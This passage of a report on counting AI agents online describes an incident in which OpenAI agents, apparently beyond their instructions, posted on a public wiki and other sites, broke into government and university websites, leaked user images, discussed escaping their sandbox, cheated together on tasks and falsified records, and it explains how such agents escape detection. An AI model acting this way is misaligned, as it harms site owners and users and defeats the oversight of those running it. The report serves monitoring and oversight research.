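Before the confirmation, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI consisted of account names and IP addresses. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as OpenAIResearcher, according to Fortune (2026). The names are weak evidence because anyone can choose one on a wiki. The wiki also publishes its visitors' IP addresses, but some of the agents used Tor or rented cloud addresses, which anyone can use. Visits from addresses linked to OpenAI were stronger evidence, because posting stopped a day after those visits began. The researchers inferred that the company had found the board and intervened.

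Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company confirmed it had operated the agents, as outsiders had concluded from public records. The outsiders could not see the agents' private reasoning or establish whether the task was part of training or a test.

### Volunteers and further sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the report's data to his AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios also reports that most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts and that much of the material had not been independently confirmed. The volunteers did not know which company's agents had written the posts on most of the newly found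 sites.

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared six investigations in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One investigator had found at least 10 new sites, another 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10, and most listed the same core group of wikis, text-sharing sites and university link shorteners.

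Many investigators recognised the agents by looking for strings of text that had appeared on DseWiki and another site at about the same time. A long identical string is strong evidence of a connection, because two strangers are unlikely to type it by chance. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A matching question is weaker evidence, since a student or a health official might look up the same figure. Some traced activity to Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI uses that cloud, but so do many other companies.

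The traces varied widely in size. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry teacher's wiki with close to 30 edits and text-sharing sites with more than 100 messages. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single web address tens of thousands of times, though a few agents could have sent all of those requests.

Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes roughly 1,000 more messages, which agents had stored in web links on four public services. Search engines that collect links indexed these links between May and July. Most of the messages had the same targets as the wiki posts, but about a third concerned subjects that the original report did not mention, such as the results of a South African cycle race. A few dozen were bare tests of unknown origin. Zenity suspects that the links came from other, undiscovered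 message boards.

### Scans on urlquery.net

The earliest traces come from urlquery.net, a free security service. Users can submit a suspicious link for a scan, in which the service opens the link in its own browser and publishes a report on what happened. Agents with restricted internet access used the service to fetch pages. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) covers about 30,000 scans, dated between November 2025 and September 2026, that may have come from agents. Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI systems, conducted the study.

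The researchers divided their evidence into higher and moderate confidence. The best evidence starts in mid-April, when thousands of scans began to use the same unusual method. The scans targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents, and their number collapsed on the same day that activity on the wiki stopped. That timing is hard to explain unless the scans and the wiki agents had a common operator.

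The method first appeared on 6 March, when a visitor looked for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The visitor requested them directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally with a small program written for the purpose. One would expect an agent to change its approach after each failure, as this visitor did, although a determined programmer might do the same.

Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were responsible for the scans in November 2025. Those scans came in bursts and targeted Thai government data and old theme-park statistics, as later visits did, but they used simpler methods and could have come from a person running an ordinary script. March is therefore a reasonable start date for the known activity, though it may have begun in November.

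Between May and June, after ordinary requests failed, the agents tried to break into the sites of a University of New Mexico library, the statistics service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Transluce linked the last two attempts to the wiki agents and found no sign that any of the three had succeeded. It could not rule out success, because urlquery.net also offers private scans that do not appear in the public record.

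The security company Asymmetric Security then spent 48 hours on the same question, using only public data, including agents' requests saved by a web archive. Its report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), found that agents had also probed sites belonging to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Agents had reached test versions of some websites, though as far as the investigators know, the agents obtained only data that was already public. Some of the agents' methods left records that had since disappeared or that outsiders could not open, so any count from these sources misses an unknown amount of activity.

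### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI said little until others had published. Willison cites a Reuters report that company officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied a related claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that when the company confirmed the incident on 5 September, it acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised to set rules within weeks for disclosing such behaviour. It had no clear duty to report the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed covers security breaches and serious harm, and agents filling up a wiki did not clearly fit either category.

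More serious incidents emerged later in the month. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company was still trying to establish how far the activity had gone, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation in June.

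One of those sites published statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent broke in on 18 June while looking for figures on medicine spending, and OpenAI says it discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). Australian officials heard about the breaches almost three months after they happened, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI-linked addresses had started visiting DseWiki three days after the Medicare break-in. If these visitors were investigating the wiki, their investigation apparently did not lead them to the Medicare break-in.

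OpenAI has far better records than any outsider, but searching them is slow. The company said it had 50 petabytes of data to review. It was using AI to help, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and was working backwards month by month, according to IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026). On 29 September the review found another break-in, from June, at a New South Wales government website, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). This was the sixth Australian government site whose owners OpenAI had notified. By early October the company had alerted more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity*.

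That total is much higher than the 23 sites on Von Arx's list, but the two are not comparable. The volunteers mainly looked for places where agents had left messages, while OpenAI could also notify organisations whose sites its agents had entered without posting anything.

### Posts, names and addresses

Press reports of thousands of agents on the wiki were probably based on the number of names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the 18,000 messages carried 3,700 distinct names, which the agents had chosen themselves. That is an average of about five messages per name.

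A name on the wiki need not correspond to one agent. Zenity found that in its own data the names were usually labels for a single message, so one agent could have used many. Copies of the same model might also independently choose an obvious name such as OpenAIResearcher. Some agents even impersonated the site's moderators. The number of agents that posted depends heavily on how they chose their names:

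| Assumption | Agents that posted |
|---|---|
| A different agent wrote each post | 18,000 |
| Two agents shared each name, on average | 7,400 |
| Each agent kept one name of its own | 3,700 |
| Each agent took a new name for each of five questions | 740 |

The first row is almost impossible because the agents held conversations, but we can't tell from the posts alone which of the other rows is closest to the truth. The table also leaves out agents that read the answers but never wrote anything.

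Counting IP addresses would give yet another figure. Willison thinks that the agents' web traffic passed through a gateway belonging to OpenAI, so a website might have recorded only a few addresses for hundreds of agents. An agent that used Tor could have appeared under several addresses, and a site that an agent reached through urlquery.net would have recorded urlquery's address. Counting only the addresses linked to OpenAI would be even less accurate, because the researchers attribute many visits from those addresses to the company's staff, including the visits on 26 June, after the agents had stopped. Investigators' own activity similarly inflated counts of the Storm botnet.

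Even if 3,700 were right, it would be a cumulative count, and the number of agents running at any one time was probably far smaller. One agent on the wiki had about 16 minutes for its first question and then a break of about 43 minutes, so a run might have lasted roughly an hour. If 3,700 agents each ran for an hour during the 30 days of main activity, an average of about five were running at any moment. In the busiest week, which produced about 72% of the posts, the average would have been about 16. Peaks would have been higher if agents started in batches, and other runs may have been much longer, but a few dozen agents at a time could have written everything on the wiki.

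### A count from inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident offers a check on this kind of reasoning because outside investigators saw OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company. Two of the investigators are from METR and the third is from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

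On 8 July OpenAI began a series of hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. They discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal server, and used this message board to look for ways to cheat. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript records the actions and reasoning of a single agent run, so counting transcripts means counting instances. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the message board and about 700 in the attack.

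The agents on this board sent an average of about 58 messages and files each. Someone who had only the 70,000 messages and assumed five per agent, as the wiki's names suggest, would have estimated about 14,000 agents, roughly 12 times too many. If the wiki agents had posted as much as the Hugging Face agents, there would have been only about 310 of them. Neither ratio is likely to fit the other swarm, because the hacking tests lasted for days and the wiki's tasks perhaps an hour, which left the wiki agents less time to post. Still, the comparison shows that a population estimate based on a message count can be wrong by a factor of ten when nobody knows how many messages the average agent sent.

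The wiki swarm may therefore have had more agents in total than the Hugging Face swarm but far fewer active at once. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. An outsider could not have calculated that share without knowing which agents had read about the attack and ignored it.

Agents' names were hard to interpret even with this much access. The investigators kept seeing the word PHASEONE and thought it was a stage of a project. They didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI. It usually referred to a later agent that had the same task as the board's founder, PHASEONE10841, and had adopted a similar name.

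The inside count also has gaps. The agents used smaller message boards as well, and the data omitted some of their activity. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. The investigators also had so much text to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These problems might change the figure of 1,200 somewhat, but hardly by a factor of ten.

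The 1,200 agents that used the board were also a small minority of those OpenAI was running for these tests. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, a perfect count of the board's users would have missed at least 94% of the agents in the tests. No similar share can be calculated for the wiki, because the number of agents that had its lookup task is unknown.

### Overlap between sites

Agents have left traces on many sites, but the public records don't show when the same agent appears on two of them. Capture–recapture requires those matches to estimate how many agents nobody found.

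None of the names on Zenity's messages appears in the wiki data. If each of the 1,000 messages had its own name, and someone treated these and the 3,700 wiki names as two lists of agents with no members in common, the version of the formula that avoids dividing by zero would give a population of about 3.7 million. But an agent that takes a new name for each message would appear under different names in the two lists, so the true overlap could be anything from none to nearly all of the agents behind Zenity's messages.

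Matching text instead of names can create the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. The agents went to these sites to copy each other's answers, so when the same string appears on two sites, one agent may have posted it and another passed it on. Matching by text would count them as one agent. Investigators also found many of the sites by searching for text from DseWiki, so the sites aren't independent samples.

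Websites are easier to match than agents, so one could estimate how many sites the agents used. If Von Arx's list of 23 and the other investigator's list of 18 had 12 sites in common, for example, the formula would give about 35. This estimate would probably be too low, because both searches started from the same wiki data and so would tend to find the same sites, and Von Arx's group may have included other people's finds in its total. Both searches would also miss sites that delete old posts, sites that search engines don't index, and agents whose messages looked nothing like those on DseWiki.

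To match individual agents, investigators would need an identifier that stays with each run, such as its transcript ID. OpenAI could compare these identifiers with the times of the public posts and publish how many runs wrote on each site, without releasing the transcripts.

### Months without notice, but no growth rate

The public records show that agents can act outside their instructions on the open internet for months without the public finding out. The agents first posted on DseWiki 103 days before the researchers' report, and the urlquery.net scans of 6 March were public for 201 days before Transluce described them. People came across the agents during that time but didn't recognise them as agents. The moderator who cleaned up DseWiki in early June took their posts for spam. The agents responded to later deletions by making backup copies.

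The records do not show whether such activity is increasing. On 4 September the public knew about one main wiki, and by 9 September Von Arx's group had counted 23 more sites, but most of the posts dated from May to July. The number of known sites rose because dozens of people had learned what to search for, and it would have risen just as fast if the agents had stopped in August.

The dates of the traces are a better guide than the dates of discovery, and urlquery.net is the best source for them because it recorded scans throughout, whether or not anyone was looking for agents. Even so, its data can't show whether the number of agents rose or fell. Scans fell sharply in June, most likely because OpenAI intervened, and the number of scans would also depend on which tasks the company was running. Cable and colleagues suggest that the models could have learned to use the service over several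 rounds of training, in which case the same number of agents would have left more traces in May than in November.

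## Registers, exposed servers and companies' own records

Some records list agents or the software that runs them, so nobody has to recognise an agent from its behaviour. A website can count its registered accounts, a scanner can count the servers that run a certain program, and a company can count the sessions it hosts. But an account, server or session may correspond to many running agents or none.

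### Accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon listed 1.5 million of them. Wiz, a security company that found the site's database open to anyone, put the number of people behind these agents at about 17,000. According to its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit how fast one person could register agents, so a short program could have created millions. It also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request.

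Few of the registered accounts posted or commented. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) covers 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts in the site's first 17 days. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), which also included comments, found 55,932 active accounts in 14 days, less than 4% of the number registered. Activity was also very uneven. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's data, and 10a Labs recorded about 5,000 posts in a single minute.

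Li then tried to work out which accounts ran without human prompting. Agents on Moltbook typically used OpenClaw, which has an agent check the site every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while human prompting should make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly even posting gives 0, and posting at random moments gives about 1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. By this rule, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced.

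| What one counts on Moltbook | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million |
| Accounts that posted or commented in two weeks | 55,932 |
| Human owners | About 17,000 |
| Accounts with at least five posts | 9,838 |
| Accounts that posted at regular intervals | 1,510 |

Li was able to test the rule after the security breach, when the site closed for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people paying close attention to those accounts.

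The rule still misclassifies some agents. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, has a coefficient of about 0.7, and it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. If the closure counts as one of the gaps, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the whole fortnight has a coefficient of just over 1, which puts it in the human-influenced group. The rule would also count a simple script on a timer as autonomous, even if it used no language model. The number of autonomous agents could therefore be higher or lower than the 1,510 regular accounts.

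### Search engines for servers

Researchers can count the servers running a particular program by searching Censys and Shodan, the search engines for exposed machines that some attackers use to choose targets. The method is the reverse of a network telescope, because researchers send the probes and other people's machines reply.

Censys probes every IPv4 address on about 200 common ports each day to see which respond (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*). It then connects to whatever responded, works out what kind of service it is, and saves the response. Software identifies the program by comparing the response with about 10,000 fingerprints, such as the title of a web page.

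Censys estimates that it covers about 98% of the services on the ten busiest ports, but only 62% of those on all 65,000 or so. It takes nine months to scan every port. Someone who moves an agent's control panel to an unusual port may therefore keep it out of the count for a long time without trying to hide it.

Other search engines report much larger totals, partly because they keep old records. Durumeric and colleagues checked samples and found that only 10% of the services listed by ZoomEye, a Chinese competitor, were still online. More than a third of the entries in Fofa, another Chinese competitor, were duplicates. Censys has an interest in this comparison, but anyone with access to the search engines could repeat it. Fingerprints that are too loose also inflate counts. Shodan reported 216,000 industrial controllers of one type because it searched for the words "operating" and "system"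 in the response, but only about 2,600 were real.

### Exposed OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw's control panel normally answers only on the computer where it runs. Some owners want to reach their agent from anywhere and open the panel to the whole internet, where scanners can find it. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes how the security company Bitsight built a probe for the program's default port and scanned the internet with it every day. Several other firms published counts in the following months:

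| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Cruz |
| Early in the year | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) |
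| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | Unnamed | Over 500,000 | *ASTELD* (2026) |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI* |

Bitsight's figure is a total over 13 days, while Censys's March figure covers only panels that answered within about a day. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 installations shared 28,663 IP addresses, so counting addresses would have given a figure almost 30% lower.

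The search rules differed as well. In January, Censys searched for page titles containing the project's two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. The project had changed its name to OpenClaw the day before, so the search could have missed panels that already used the new name. The March search covered only four ports, so it would miss a panel that its owner had put behind an ordinary web server. Shodan's simplest search finds only programs whose first reply includes their name, and CyberDesserts, a security blog, warns that this can give a figure a thousand times lower than fingerprinting.

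The figure of 500,000 is about eight times Censys' count from the same period. *ASTELD*, a proposed classification of agents, takes the higher figure from other reports and doesn't explain how they arrived at it. Old and duplicate records could account for the gap, so Censys' count is more credible.

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about half between February and the end of March as owners reacted to security warnings, but it compares figures from two different firms. Censys' own counts nearly tripled between January and March and then fell by about a seventh by July, though its method changed in the meantime. Exposure may well have peaked in February, but nobody can tell from these figures how high the peak was.

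None of the counts includes private installations. Owners can keep the panel on their own computer, reach it through a private network, or use a relay such as Cloudflare Tunnel, and Censys found no reliable figures for how many do. The total in July would be about 540,000 if a tenth of all installations were exposed, or 5.4 million if one in a hundred were.

The number of installations found by scans can also fall while the total rises, because scans miss private installations. Suppose 600,000 installations exist and 10% are exposed, so a scan finds 60,000. If the total then doubles while warnings reduce the exposed share to 4%, the next scan finds 48,000, which is 20% fewer.

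Even a perfect count of installations would not show how many agents are running. A panel shows that someone installed the program, but that person may run several agents through it or may have forgotten about it weeks ago.

Some agents built to break into computers also have exposed panels. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet and warns network owners, now searches for 15 programs of this kind every day. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Installations of one program, PentestCode, tripled overnight to more than 600. A single operator could have caused such a jump, or a change in the fingerprint the scanner uses to recognise the program. Some of the installations belong to security teams that test their own networks with permission.

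Shadowserver also runs honeypots, a rare link between installed software and actual attacks. In two weeks, just over 80 addresses that ran these programs sent traffic to the honeypots, about 2% of the number exposed on 23 November. The other installations may have been idle, or attacking targets that the honeypots did not resemble. The 4,200 would not include attackers who kept their panels private.

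### Servers that run a model

An agent's owner can run its language model on their own machine instead of paying a company for one. Ollama, a popular free program for running such models, has no built-in password protection, and some common ways of installing it leave it open to the internet.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed every IPv4 address for Ollama each day for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day, and the median address appeared on five. On an average day about 775 new addresses appeared and 761 disappeared, so the daily total looked steady while most of the individual servers changed. (Some of the turnover probably comes from servers that kept running under a new address, as infected machines did in botnets.)

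Xu and colleagues cite an industry figure of 175,000 exposed Ollama servers alongside their own results. That figure is much closer to their yearly total than to any of their daily counts, which never exceeded about 17,000. It is probably a cumulative count that readers have mistaken for the number of servers online at one time.

An exposed model server is even weaker evidence of an agent than an exposed control panel, because it may answer one person's questions, supply a hundred agents, or do nothing. By January 2026 around 40% of the exposed servers offered a tiny model called SmolLM2, which is far too weak to run a capable agent. Some of the servers may also be honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract attackers. From October 2025 one of the most common versions was an Ollama release from early 2024, the last before the developers fixed a serious flaw. Xu and colleagues interpret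 old versions as a sign of neglected servers, but a honeypot operator would also choose this vulnerable version.

Censys' broadest count combines many such programs. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) counts 267,915 servers with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months. The largest group, 113,926 servers, runs n8n, which automates office tasks and often follows fixed steps set by a person. An earlier preview (Censys, 2026) had put the total at over 294,000 addresses. The revised total is 9% lower, but the growth rate hardly changed, so the growth rate is more dependable than the total. However, it measures the spread of exposed software, and agents are only part of that software.

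### Downloads of agent tools

Agents act through tools, and developers publish many of these tools openly. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* monitored public collections of MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services, and identified 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Within a year the number of tools rose from about 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

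The researchers sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it, or change something in the outside world. Tools of the last kind, such as those that control a browser or run code, rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads in 16 months. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the same study but gives the starting share as 27%.) The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

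Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents exist. If the service in the earlier price-comparison example set up each of its 50 instances on a fresh virtual machine, one job would add 50 downloads of every tool it used. A service that kept a stored copy would add one download and could run instances from it for months. Agents can also use tools that run on someone else's server without downloading them. The number of published tools has become harder to interpret too, because developers can now use AI to produce a tool in minutes, even if nobody will ever use it. AI helped to write 55% of the new servers in January 2026, compared with 6% a year before.

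The shift towards tools that act is better evidence, since repeated downloads would not obviously favour one kind of tool over another. But the data come largely from one distribution channel for Python software, and UK AISI warns that this may underrepresent regions that use other channels. About half of the downloads of action tools came from the United States and about 5% from China, whereas roughly half of the exposed OpenClaw installations in March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies.

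### Agents on company computers

An employer can look for agents on the machines it owns, where encryption and shared addresses matter much less. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows computers that scans for agents every hour. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software. For any agent, someone could write a "behavioural twin" that does the same things but connects to a service without AI.

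Their detector therefore checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, and combines this with configuration files, installed software and the computer's record of past programs. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and a set of ordinary programs, with five repetitions on one computer. The detector found each agent in most of its runs and flagged no twins, while two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the test is too small to rank detectors, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms there would be in a company with thousands of computers.

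The detector's main weakness was timing, because a single scan found an intermittently running agent only about one time in three. If each scan is an independent chance, eight hourly scans during a working day would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent at least once (1 − (2/3)^8). A day's scans combined would then count nearly all of these agents, while a single scan would count about a third of them. Every scan could still miss an agent that always runs for a few minutes between scans.

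The detector also misses agents that run inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine and agents that a company such as GitHub runs in the cloud, which leave nothing on the laptop. Few employers would publish their results anyway. A security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' computers, which Canale and Soulis cite, found at least one MCP server on about half of them, so the number of agents on office machines is probably large.

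### What only the companies can count

A company that hosts agents can record how many sessions start each day, how long each one lasts, how many run at once, and how often a person approves an action or stops the agent. An outsider can't observe these approvals and stops, because a session in which someone approves every command may send a website the same requests as one that runs unattended overnight.

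Published totals don't show how many agents run at once unless the company also reports how long each session lasts. GitHub reported that its coding agent created more than a million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, in its first five months, or about 6,600 a day. If each one took a single half-hour session, an average of about 140 sessions were running at once. If each took five hours, the average was about 1,400. GitHub could settle this by publishing the average session length.

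Adding up several companies' figures would not give the size of the whole population either. One firm may supply the model, another the harness and a third the computer, and each could count the same session. Some agents reach their models through a reseller, so the model's developer may see thousands of agents as one large customer. No company has records of an agent that runs an open model on its owner's hardware.

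Company records are most useful when the boundaries are clear, as they were when investigators counted transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. For routine statistics, companies would first have to agree on which of them reports a session that several can see. The firm that runs the harness would be a sensible choice, because it knows when the agent's loop starts and stops.

### Signed requests and agent identifiers

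Websites could count agents much more easily if agents identified themselves reliably, but most don't. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* reports that 21 of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven publish a stable user-agent string and a range of IP addresses that a website could check, and almost as many use strings that look like Chrome's.

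Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. The operator creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. Its agent uses the private key to sign each request, along with the name of the site it is visiting and the time the signature expires. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor can copy an agent's user-agent string but can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature copied from an old request soon expires.

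This proves which operator is responsible for a request, but not how many agents that operator runs. All 50 instances in the price-comparison example could sign with the same key. Other proposals would therefore give each instance its own identifier, linked to a responsible operator. Two websites could then tell whether the same instance had visited both, and capture–recapture would become practical for agents that take part.

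An identifier that lets websites match agents would also let them track the people using those agents. If someone's personal agent books a clinic appointment and later applies for a job under the same identifier, the two sites could link the visits. Giving the agent a different identifier on each site would prevent this but would also remove the overlap that capture–recapture depends on. A reasonable compromise is to give each run a new identifier that expires when the run ends. Sites could then match visits from a single task but not build a history of the user.

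The reliability of identifiers depends on the rules for issuing them. If an operator can create as many identifiers as it likes at no cost, the register will have the same problem as Moltbook. A fee or an identity check would discourage fake entries, but it would also keep out people who run free agent software at home.

### The proposed census

*The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) calls for a public "agentic census". Chopra, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, expects tens of billions of agents within a decade and wants governments to know where they work and what they can do. Official statistics record how many software engineers work in North Carolina, for example, but not how many coding agents work alongside them. Chopra argues that if no public body collects this information, only the companies that run the agents will have it, and they will see economic disruption coming before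 local governments do.

Chopra's team has built a demonstration called Project Iceberg, which estimates that automation could affect 116,000 workers in North Carolina. The estimate is based on which human tasks AI could perform, not on how many agents are in use. A census of agents would need a list to work from. Censuses of people rely on home addresses, but agents have nothing similar unless operators register them or companies report their sessions.

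For economic statistics, a voluntary register that covered most commercial agents would be good enough, since the largest operators probably run most of them and have little reason to hide. For safety, it would mainly help investigators rule out legitimate agents. Suppose a website receives 10,000 visits from agents, 10 of them from rogue ones. If 90% of the legitimate agents sign their requests, investigators have about 1,000 unsigned visits to examine, and about one in 100 of these is rogue. If only half sign, the share falls to about one in 500. Many unsigned agents would still be harmless, so a lack of registration would be weak grounds for suspicion.

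Rogue agents would not register themselves, but some could still send signed requests. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki appear to have used the company's gateway for at least part of their web traffic. If that gateway had signed their requests and the wiki had checked signatures, the moderator who deleted the first posts as spam in June could have traced them to OpenAI the same day. An agent that had copied itself to a hijacked server would have no such gateway, but it might steal a legitimate operator's key, and the register would then count it as one of that operator's agents.

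## Estimating numbers when agents avoid detection

Every method of counting agents misses some, so researchers have to correct for them. Any correction relies on an assumption about agents that nobody has data on, and that assumption is hardest to defend when the agents are trying to hide.

### Agents with no chance of detection

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and two independent instruments, such as a honeypot network and a website's detector, each have a 50% chance of detecting any given agent. Each instrument lists about 500 agents, and about 250 appear on both lists. Capture–recapture estimates the population as 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000, which is correct.

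If there are also 9,000 agents that neither instrument can detect, the lists and the estimate stay the same, but the estimate is now a tenth of the true number. Running both instruments for longer would not correct the error.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes the same problem with animals. If some animals have no chance of capture, an analyst can at best estimate the number of others. Link writes that analysts generally dismiss this by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. That answer is less satisfactory for rogue agents, because the unobservable part may be the most dangerous.

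Agents that are merely hard to detect cause a similar problem. All three populations in this table produce the same two lists, on average:

| Population | Length of each list | On both lists | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, each with a 50% chance of detection by each instrument | 500 | 250 | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000, plus 9,000 with no chance | 500 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 375 agents with an 80% chance and 4,000 with a 5% chance | 500 | 250 | 4,375 |

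A third instrument with the same detection chances would distinguish the last population from the first, because about 190 agents would appear on all three lists instead of 125, but it would not reveal the 9,000. More lists don't fully solve the problem even when every member of the population is detectable. In Link's example with five rounds of trapping, two standard assumptions about how the chance of capture varies between animals predict almost identical data. If researchers caught 100 different animals, one assumption would imply that they had missed 83 and the other 156, and only an extremely large sample could show which was right.

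Link had raised the issue a year earlier, and statisticians disagreed about how serious it was. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) replied with a general test for when the data determine the population size. The data are sufficient, for example, if the chances of capture are known to follow a particular family of curves. Link accepts this but sees no good reason to prefer one family over another.

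*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that every estimate from overlapping lists needs an untestable assumption about how the unseen members relate to the seen ones, and that researchers who cannot justify one should not publish an estimate. Company records might justify such an assumption for commercial agents, but it is hard to think of a good justification for agents that hide.

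### Growth that doesn't show

On average, the number of agents that an instrument detects is the population multiplied by the detection probability. As *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains, estimating a population therefore comes down to estimating that probability. If it changes over time, the trend in sightings can be badly misleading. Here the population doubles every six months while the detection probability halves:

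| Month | Agents | Detection probability | Expected sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 |
| 12 | 40,000 | 0.25% | 100 |
| 18 | 80,000 | 0.125% | 100 |
| 24 | 160,000 | 0.0625% | 100 |

The population has grown 16-fold, but the number of sightings has not changed. Conversely, a stable population appears to grow when detectors improve, as happened in September when volunteers learned what to search for on public wikis.

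Comparing lists from two instruments can reveal the change when all agents become harder to detect together, but not when some become undetectable. If the 1,000 agents in the first example become 2,000, and each instrument's chance of detecting any one of them falls from 50% to 25%, both lists still contain about 500 agents. The overlap falls from 250 to 125, however, so the estimate correctly rises to 2,000. If the original 1,000 instead stay as visible as before and the 1,000 newcomers are undetectable, the overlap stays at 250 and the estimate stays at 1,000.

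### Reasons to expect a detection gap

*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), is a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on agents that carry out cyberattacks. It predicts that these agents will be much harder to detect than conventional attacks, for three reasons.

1. Agents vary their behaviour. Security software often recognises an attack because it resembles an earlier one, and an agent that acts differently each time gives the software less to recognise.
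2. One attack may involve several companies' models and computers. Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025, and had a good view of it because the attackers were using its own agent, Claude Code. A later attack on Mexican government bodies used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could see all of it.
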